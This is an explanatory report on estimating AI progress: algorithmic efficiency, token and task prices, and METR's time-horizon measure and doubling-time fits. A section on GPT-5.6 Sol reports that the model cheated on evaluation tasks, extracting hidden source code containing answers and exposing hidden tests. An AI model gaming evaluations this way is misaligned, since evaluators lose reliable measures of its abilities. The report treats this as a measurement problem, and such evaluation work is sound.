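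Better training data also complicate these estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that data quality may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. If a developer removes errors and repetition from its training text and adds good worked examples, the same algorithm reaches the same score with less compute. All of the estimates above would count this as higher efficiency. Gains from data and gains from algorithms may spread at different speeds, because anyone can copy a published algorithm but a company can keep its data private. The same review warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

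### Gains that grow with compute

The estimates so far assume that an efficiency gain is the same multiple for small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by trying to rebuild the 22,000-fold gain from its parts.

They trained a small modern transformer, swapped its newer components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the type of network that was common in language modelling before the transformer, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. According to the literature, innovations that they could not test, such as better tokenizers and data selection, added less than a factor of ten.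 At small scale, they could therefore account for less than a factor of 100 of the 22,000-fold gain.

They next trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, and the gap between the two widened with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated this gap to a factor of about 77 for the training runs of 2017. For those of 2023, they extrapolated a total gain of 3,360 times from all the changes they considered. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data contributed a factor of 3.7. Multiplied together, these give about 1,300, or 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

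The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a 2023 frontier model, so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation. The widening gap is better supported, because Gundlach and colleagues observed it within the range they tested.

The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, so the estimated doubling time depends on which method is used as the reference. If the transformer had been the only invention since 2017 and developers had simply kept increasing their compute, each year's largest transformer would have beaten an LSTM of equal compute by a wider margin than the year before. Efficiency measured relative to the LSTM would have shown steady exponential progress, while efficiency measured relative to the 2017 transformer would have shown none. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress over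 time is therefore an effect of larger compute budgets.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the point in algebra. Researchers seldom observe algorithmic progress itself, so they usually assume that capability is the product of algorithmic quality and training compute, C = A × T, and calculate A as C/T. The paper contrasts this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

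In this version, better algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to use them. If A stays at 1,000 while T rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 100 to 10,000. Someone who divides by T would conclude that algorithms had improved tenfold, from 10 to 100, although they had not changed. The paper also offers a more hopeful reading of the evidence, in which researchers found methods suited to large scale because compute was growing. If compute had stayed constant, they might have looked for different methods.

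These results seem to conflict with MIRI's finding that small budgets catch up very quickly because the two analyses count different things. Gundlach and colleagues studied mostly network design and pre-training, while MIRI's figures also include distillation, post-training and any improvements developers made to their data. Small models could gain little from newer network designs and still catch up fast by these other routes.

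### The densing law

The same logic can apply to a model's size instead of its training compute. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), from a group at Tsinghua University, defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it has. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. The paper fits a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density achieved so far, plotted against release date. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), the fit used 29 open base models and gave a doubling time of about 3.3 months.

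At that rate, density rises about 12-fold a year, so developers could match a 70-billion-parameter model a year later with fewer than 6 billion parameters. Training compute does not necessarily fall 12-fold, because it is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer who halves the parameters and doubles the training tokens uses the same amount of training compute, but the resulting model needs roughly half the FLOP per token in use.

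The law also holds for only some abilities. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested it on factual questions with 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, relating accuracy to release date and the logarithm of model size. If density for factual knowledge had doubled every 3.5 months, as it has on reasoning benchmarks, accuracy at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. It rose by 0.13, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newer small models reason better than old ones of the same size, but they do not appear to hold more facts. A halving time estimated from reasoning tests would therefore be badly wrong for someone who needs a small model to replace a large one as a source of knowledge.

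### Price per token

Developers usually quote prices per million tokens, and analysts track the lowest price at which a user can get a given benchmark score. In 2025 Epoch AI did this for several performance levels on six benchmarks, using three years of data. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all levels, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50, or 200 counting only data since January 2024. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest declines were the most recent and might not last. MIRI did a similar calculation with its index thresholds and got a median of 37 and a weighted average of 82.

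These prices are for a fixed level of performance. Prices within a market segment fall much more slowly, because the models in it keep improving. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to algorithms. Chips get cheaper, companies use them more efficiently, and competition reduces profit margins. Hernandez and Brown noted that entrants in a public contest cut the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, while the FLOP needed for that accuracy had fallen only tenfold.

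Models with an open licence help isolate the algorithmic part of the fall in prices. Many companies can host the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* found that the prices of these models had fallen more slowly than prices overall, and more evenly across levels of quality. Part of the difference may be due to cheap open models forcing down the prices of closed ones.

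### Price per completed task

A price per token does not tell a user what a job will cost, because models differ in how many tokens they produce. The cost of a task is

price per token × number of tokens used

If the price per token falls to a tenth and the model writes 20 times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. Reasoning models can raise the cost of a task by writing more tokens, and MIRI gives an example from Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which was released about seven and a half months earlier, and took roughly a tenth of the compute to train. But the newer model was more expensive to use because it cost a similar amount per token and used many more tokens.

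Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore tracked the cost of running whole benchmarks. For frontier models, the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell 5- to 10-fold a year, far less than the median 50-fold fall in token prices. They then restricted the analysis to open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left algorithmic progress of about 3-fold a year.

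*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the estimates behind the figure of 3. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1.3 a year. The algorithmic factor was 3.22 (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75) for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This factor varied strongly with the score chosen.

| Price measured | Factor per year | Halving time |
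|---|---|---|
| Tokens at a fixed benchmark score (Epoch AI) | 9 to 900, median 50 | 3.8 to 1.2 months, median 2.1 |
| Tokens at a fixed index score (MIRI) | 37 (median), 82 (weighted average) | 2.3 and 1.9 months |
| Benchmark run at a fixed score (*The Price of Progress*) | 5 to 10 | 5.2 to 3.6 months |
| The same for open models, without hardware gains | about 3 | 7.6 months |
| Tokens from economy models (Du) | 1.9 | 13 months |
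| Tokens from mid-tier models (Du) | 1.6 | 19 months |

The factor of 3 resembles other estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, compares it with the 8-month halving from *Algorithmic progress in language models* and a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three halving times are 7½, 8 and 6 months. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. There was no particular reason for the figures to match, since the first concerns the cost of using models, the second concerns the compute for pre-training them up to 2023, and the third is an informed guess.

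The estimated halving time depends on the regression method, even when the prices and tasks are the same. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports three halving times for the Aider Polyglot coding benchmark. Ordinary regression, which minimises errors in the logarithm of cost, gave 2.43 months. Inverse regression, which minimises errors in the date, gave 1.03 months, and a method that allows for errors in both gave 1.41 months. These methods produce different slopes when points scatter widely around a trend. Costs would fall by a factor of about 31 per year at the slowest of these rates and more than 3,000 at the fastest.

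Users' bills can rise even as the price of a fixed capability falls. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks had been growing by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. A user who always moves to the best model therefore pays more, even though last year's performance now costs much less.

It is still unclear how the average user's cost per task is changing. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu built a price index for AI services using hedonic regression, which estimates how much of a price reflects quality so that the index can compare services of equal quality. Statistical agencies use the same technique for goods such as computers. To calculate the price per completed task, Zhu multiplied each model's posted price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests.

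From April 2025, the central estimate for all models together is that the quality-adjusted price per task rose, but the interval extends from a substantial fall to a much larger rise. Zhu's data therefore cannot show whether the price rose or fell. The main weakness is that Zhu had to apply recent token counts to earlier months, so two-thirds of the observations use counts measured later. A fall in the price per task would also be easiest to see in the models that offered the lowest cost for their performance, but the data include only 14 of the 87 such models between April 2025 and July 2026.

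## How a task time horizon is measured

A time horizon measures what a model can do, in minutes of skilled human work, whereas training compute, efficiency and price describe what it takes to build or run one. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

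### Ability in minutes

Ability has no natural unit. The standard tool examiners use to measure it is item response theory, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A person has an even chance of answering a question correctly when its difficulty equals their ability. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and one person's score can depend on who else took the test.

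Kwa and colleagues measured a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time it takes a skilled person. A model's ability is the task length, in minutes, at which it has a 50% chance of success. METR can calculate this for one model without data on any others.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its values. METR treats a task as a single piece of work that nobody can easily divide, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals the next fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each take one.

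### Tasks, people and runs

The original set had 170 tasks from three collections.

- Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) has 66 single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password.
- HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, from about a minute to 30 hours. In a nine-minute task, the person or model fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour one, they make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.
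- RE-Bench has seven research problems in machine learning, each rated at eight hours.

METR has since enlarged the set to 228 tasks from the same three collections.

Most of the people timed were contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and averaged about five years' experience. They had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

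A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully, which is the nth root of the n times multiplied together. If one person needs one hour and another four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half. People's times on the same task often differ several-fold, and the geometric mean is less sensitive to one slow person. It also predicted the models' success better. With the ordinary mean, the average times would be about 25% higher, according to a January 2026 METR note by Thomas Kwa. For RE-Bench, everyone instead had a fixed eight hours, and the pass mark was the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

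To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands and read the results. The model then attempts each task several times independently, about eight times in the original paper and six more recently. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating before METR calculates the horizon.

### Reading off the horizon

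METR assumes that a model's chance p of completing a task falls with the task's length t along an S-shaped logistic curve:

logit p = a − b · log₂ t

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). It is 0 at p = 50% and 1.39 at p = 80%, where the odds are four to one. With task length t in minutes, a is the model's logit on a one-minute task, and b is how much the logit falls each time the task length doubles. METR chooses the a and b that make the model's recorded passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

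At 50% the left side is 0, so log₂ t₅₀ = a/b, and

t₅₀ = 2^(a/b)

At 80% the left side is 1.39, which gives

t₈₀ = 2^((a − 1.39)/b) = t₅₀ · 2^(−1.39/b)

METR (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original tasks. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings, so b is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.4, and a is about 3.3. (METR's own formula uses the natural logarithm of time, which makes the slope 0.58 and leaves the horizons unchanged.) At these values, the odds of success fall by a third each time task length doubles. The curve predicts 96% success on one-minute tasks, 71% on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks.

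Because the curve is so shallow, a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot. The logit of 60% is 0.41, almost exactly the value of b for Opus 4.5, so if the model's success rate on five-hour tasks had been 60% instead of 50%, with the same slope, its horizon would have doubled to nearly ten hours.

METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same a and b, which every task in the set influences, so the two horizons are not independent estimates. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the 20% horizon must be as far above the 50% horizon on that scale as the 80% horizon is below it. For Opus 4.5, the 20% horizon is therefore 52 hours, longer than any task METR has. If a model gets better at very long tasks, its curve flattens, and its 80% horizon can fall even though it has not got worse at anything. Kwa calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" in his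 note for METR.

Failures on short tasks can also raise a strong model's 50% horizon, as Alexander Barry found in an analysis for METR (2026). He altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. A steep logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few careless failures flatten the fitted curve, and for a strong model a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves that Barry tried lowered the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

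An error in METR's code had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the code penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 289-minute figure for Opus 4.5 and the values for o3 and GPT-5 in the first section predate the correction.

Even with a perfect fit, the 50% in a 50% horizon is an average success rate across tasks of that length, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be far from it. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its horizon. The model passed about a third of the tasks on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

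### How well METR knows the human times

According to the statisticians Drew Nguyen and Fithian, METR has no usable human completion time for 29% of the 228 tasks, usually because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's estimate instead. The gap is largest among the long tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

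Even the measured times are rough. Barry estimated for METR that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert figures fall within a factor of 4. These random errors probably make the strongest models' horizons too long, because a task is more likely to appear among the longest if its recorded time is too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels. To estimate the effect, Barry added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested the 50% horizons of the best models should be about 30% lower, though he could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. Capping every task at eight hours lowered these horizons by 10% to 15%.

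Other errors make tasks look shorter than they are. METR averages only the successful attempts, and on longer tasks, often more than half of the attempts failed. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a forum post by someone who wrote one of the tasks, gives a hypothetical example. One task takes people from 1 to 10 hours, and another takes from 1 to 100. If most people stop after eight hours and only those who finish count, both tasks get about the same recorded time.

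When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to their human testers, failures included, the testers had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. That is shorter than o3's 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues consider the figure artificially low, because people often failed for reasons that do not apply to a model, such as boredom or an interruption, and the pay scheme encouraged them to abandon a task for one where they expected to earn more. Still, by this calculation a model with an eight-hour horizon has far outperformed METR's testers rather than just matched them.

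The forum post criticizes the expert figures more harshly. METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Those figures rested mainly on the hours that the contributor's own tester had reported, and both the contributor and the tester earned more if the number was higher. Yet the trend hardly changed when the contributor re-ran the analysis without any tasks whose times were estimated, probably because the models of early 2025 almost never completed those tasks. If a model fails a task, labeling the task 10 hours or 18 makes little difference to the curve. But if the model passes, a wrong label can lengthen its horizon, so these errors matter more for the models of 2026 than they did for those in the original paper.

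### Whose minutes, and what kind of work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR timed too few people, and the wrong ones. For HCAST, METR recruited 140 engineers, mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the tasks in the original set had about three successful timings each. Witkin also objects to the pay of $50 to $100 an hour, because slower workers earned more.

METR paid testers by the hour, which could have encouraged them to work slowly, but it also paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating everyone else's time. The speed bonus was the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task. A tester who took twice the average time would have earned about the same amount in extra wages, so the two incentives roughly offset each other.

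A more serious problem is that the measured length of a task can depend heavily on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix a few issues in METR's software that its maintainers had already fixed, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one issue, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success on these issues was consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer with no knowledge of the project could complete in two hours. Someone who knows the project well might finish the same task in ten minutes.

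Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR itself lists several ways they differ from real work. A program scores every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and the environment hardly changes unless the agent changes it. Kwa and colleagues also scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks from 0 to 16 for "messiness", with one point for each feature that might make real work harder. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

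No model completed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. The figure is low partly because the messier tasks also tended to be longer, but among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness still lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. This supports Witkin's point about the level of the horizons, which would probably be shorter in ordinary work. But the models improved about equally fast on both halves. On tasks of under an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in each half between January 2023 and May 2025. METR therefore found no sign that progress was slower on messy tasks, though it could not check this on work as messy as a research paper.

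Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers during training. He could determine whether solutions were public for 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original set, and 11 of these had public solutions. Barry tested the effect for METR by leaving out the 34 tasks in the newer set whose solutions he counted as public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because the omitted tasks included all five RE-Bench tasks that METR still used, on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry thinks the model is simply good at this kind of problem. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the published values, but a few tasks can still have a large effect on a model's horizon.

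### Equal multiples and equal gains

In METR's formula, the logit falls by the same b with each doubling of task length, whether from 2 minutes to 4 or from 8 hours to 16. Nguyen and Fithian found the flat region mentioned in the first section, between about 2 and 30 minutes, by replacing this straight line with a curve:

logit p = a − b · f(log₂ t)

Here f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve built from short pieces, and it can rise or stay flat but not fall. All the models share f and b, but each has its own a. When METR tried splines, it fitted a separate one for each model, which left too little data for each.

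Their second version is a full item response model. It gives every task its own difficulty:

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + effect of the task's family + effect of the task itself

This version allows a two-hour task to be easier or harder for an AI than other two-hour tasks. It also allows for the tendency of repeated runs on a task to end the same way. If runs were independent, METR's curve would imply that about 60% of the sets of runs were all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Eight runs on one task therefore provide much less information than single runs on eight different tasks.

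To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, and both of their statistical models did better on average than the straight line in all 12. Most of the improvement was for AI models from the GPT-4 era, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new horizon estimates for those AI models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, all the methods gave nearly the same curve.

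Within the flat region, a large difference in horizon represents little difference in ability. A model with a 15-minute horizon has only slightly better odds of success than one with a 4-minute horizon, at every task length from 15 seconds to 16 hours. One cause of the flatness may be that people spent much of their time on short tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which makes a task longer without making it harder for an AI. METR reviewed recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes and found that this often took between a quarter and three-quarters of the time.

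GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so the first three doublings after it, which reached about half an hour, required less improvement than later ones. But Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Their item response model gives each AI an ability score that does not use minutes. When they stretched and shifted these scores to match METR's chart, the scores accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons, and matched them visibly better than the corrected horizons did. The straight-line method draws on a model's results at every task length, so it may have estimated general ability quite well even while it converted that ability into the wrong number of minutes. But ability scores, like those on the ECI, have no doubling time. A doubling of the horizon depends on the conversion to minutes through f, which is unreliable in the flat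 region.

Nguyen and Fithian do not answer Witkin's criticism, because they assume that the tasks represent real work and that the human times are meaningful. They also warn that f could become flat or steep again beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks.

### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

The value of p in the formula depends on what counts as success. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this definition affected the estimated time horizon more than any choice of curve did. METR (2026) found that the model cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests.

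METR normally marks such runs as failures, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

| Runs in which the model cheated | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting the runs as failures makes the horizon too short if the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes makes it too long if it could not. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

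METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark results shared by OpenAI to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. The time horizon contributed little to this judgment, which relied on the kinds of evidence that time horizons were meant to improve on.

### Running out of tasks

To measure a model's horizon well, METR needs many tasks of about that length, which the model passes about half the time. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks lay between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the best models of 2025. When a model passes most of the available tasks, its curve crosses 50% near or beyond the end of the data. This saturation makes every problem described above worse, because the measured horizon then depends on a few long tasks, their estimated lengths and the assumed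 shape of the curve.

METR calculates its published intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and runs and redoing the fit each time. For Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, the 95% interval around 4 hours 49 minutes ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote for METR that he had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The newer set has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer, and the upper end of the interval dropped from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The intervals leave out errors in the human times, so the full uncertainty is larger. Comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the individual values, since an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' values in the same direction.

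METR (2026) described the enlarged task set as "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February 2026. In May it reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" (95% interval 8.5 to 55 hours) for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Barry points out that this version seems notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched on 7 April.

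Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they are expensive to make and to time. One of the paper's authors told the HCAST contributor that timing people had already cost more than $150,000. A hundred new 30-hour tasks, with three successful timings each, would need 9,000 hours of skilled work even if nobody failed, more than three times the total for the original paper. At the rates METR paid for HCAST, that would cost $450,000 to $900,000 before bonuses. Success on long, realistic tasks is also harder to define, and a person often has to grade the result.

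## How a doubling time is fitted to time horizons

METR derives a doubling time from its time horizons with a second fit. The logistic curve gives one horizon for each model. METR then plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and finds the straight line closest to the points. The slope of such a line is used to calculate the figure people quote when they say that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every so many months.

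### The line and the models on it

The equation of the line is

log₂ h = c + d/T

where h is a model's horizon in minutes, d its release date in days, c the height of the line on day 0, and T the doubling time in days. METR picks the c and T that make the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible in total. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a critique of the trend, cite METR's own measure of the fit, which is that the line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms.

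The release dates enter the calculation only at this stage. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without them, so the method does not force the horizons to rise with release date. They therefore call the exponential growth "entirely empirical".

METR treats each horizon as exact when it fits the line, so less certain horizons count as much as more certain ones. The newest horizons are the least certain. METR's 95% interval for the original GPT-4 ran from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, a factor of about 4. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of 12.

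METR fits the line only to frontier models, which were 17 of the 33 models it had measured on its original tasks. Including a small, cheap model released in 2025 would lower the line without showing what the best models of 2025 could do. But selecting models this way may also bias the slope a little. A model joins the frontier when its measured horizon exceeds those of all earlier models, so an overestimate improves its chances. If the overestimates were equally large in every year, they would raise the whole line without changing its slope. They are probably larger for recent models, because measurement has become noisier, and this would make the line too steep.

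The series also has gaps. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time horizon.

### A worked example

The last column below gives doubling times derived from the values in METR's January 2026 table. Each is calculated with the two-point formula from the first section, using one model and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025 and which had a horizon of 320 minutes. METR did not publish these doubling times itself.

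| Model | Release date | Horizon | Days before Opus 4.5 | Doublings up to Opus 4.5 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 min | 986 | 6.51 | 151 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 min | 273 | 2.42 | 113 days |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 min | 222 | 1.40 | 158 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 min | 109 | 0.58 | 188 days |

All four pairs end at the same model, but the longest doubling time is two-thirds longer than the shortest. Someone could choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the starting model to show that progress was speeding up, or GPT-5 to show that it was slowing down.

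Doubling times calculated over short gaps are especially sensitive to measurement error. If METR had measured Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes instead of 320, which is 20% lower and well inside its interval of 170 to 729, every row would have 0.32 fewer doublings. That is more than half of the 0.58 doublings in the pair with GPT-5, whose doubling time would rise from 188 days to 422, but only a twentieth of the 6.51 in the pair with GPT-4, whose doubling time would rise from 151 days to 159.

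A regression uses all five models at once. With y for the logarithm of the horizon and bars for averages, the slope is

1/T = Σ(d − d̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(d − d̄)²

For these five models, the numerator is 3,987 and the denominator is 602,270, so the slope is 0.00662 doublings per day and T is 151 days. If Opus 4.5's time horizon drops to 256 minutes, T rises only to 155 days. The regression is steadier than an estimate from two models because the other four models limit how far the line moves, and because nobody has to choose which two to compare.

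Five points are still very few for a regression. The formula weights each model by its distance in time from the average date, and GPT-4, released almost two years before the others, accounts for three-quarters of the denominator. This is why the regression gives the same doubling time, 151 days, as a calculation from GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 alone. Without GPT-4, a regression on the four 2025 models gives 120 days.

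The line through all five points accounts for 98.6% of the variation in their logarithms, slightly more than METR's line does, even though pairs of points along it give doubling times from 113 to 188 days. A percentage this high is easy to reach when the horizons grow ninetyfold from first to last. METR's 98% therefore shows that horizons rose greatly and fairly smoothly, but it is weak evidence that the rate stayed constant.

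### What the interval covers

METR estimates the uncertainty in T with the same resampling procedure it uses for single horizons. For each new sample of task families, tasks and runs, it recalculates every model's horizon and fits a new line. The spread of the resulting doubling times gives the interval. For models released since 2023, measured on the enlarged set of 228 tasks, METR reports a doubling time of 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days.

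The interval for the doubling time is much narrower than the intervals for the horizons. Its upper end, 161, is one and a half times its lower end, 107, while the upper end for Opus 4.5's horizon is more than four times the lower end. Errors that all models share do not affect the slope.

The interval shows how much T would vary if METR wrote a different set of tasks of the same kind and ran the models again. The procedure keeps the models, their release dates and the starting year fixed, so the interval does not reflect the earlier difference between 151 and 120 days from dropping GPT-4. The procedure also assumes that growth was exponential and that the recorded human times are right.

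ErnestScribbler tested the assumption about human times. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Such a small change is plausible because, if the oldest model's horizon rose by 28% and the newest model's by 47%, the growth between them would increase by only 0.2 of a doubling, which is 3% of the growth from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

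### Starting years and task sets

METR published its first trend in March 2025, using the 170 tasks that it now calls Time Horizon 1 (TH1). In January 2026 it replaced that set with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the originals were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. METR fitted the trend to both sets from three starting years. The ranges are 95% intervals.

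| Models in the fit | TH1 (170 tasks) | TH1.1 (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using TH1 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The slowest of these rates multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year and the fastest by 17. METR gives no interval for the fits to data since 2024, which show the fastest growth and use the shortest stretch of data. It describes 196 days as seven months, but 196 days is closer to six and a half months. Over three years, doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 48, while doubling every seven months multiplies it by 35.

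The starting year affects the doubling time more than the tasks do. On TH1, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 nearly halves the doubling time, while changing the tasks shortens it by at most about a fifth. METR could not rerun the three oldest models on the new tasks and carried over their old values. Those models cover the first four years of the series, so they strongly influence the slope. The 196 days in the right-hand column therefore do not independently confirm the 196 in the left-hand column.

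Among models released between 2023 and 2025, METR's change of tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that for the November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6. The estimates rose by 7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 11% for Opus 4.5, 29% for o3 and 55% for GPT-5. The doubling time calculated from only the March 2023 GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 shortened from 172 days to 151, and about four-fifths of that change came from the lower estimate for GPT-4.

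METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. METR also points out that the old interval applies to an entirely new set of tasks, whereas TH1 and TH1.1 share most of their tasks. This overlap should make their results closer than those from two independent sets, so the agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

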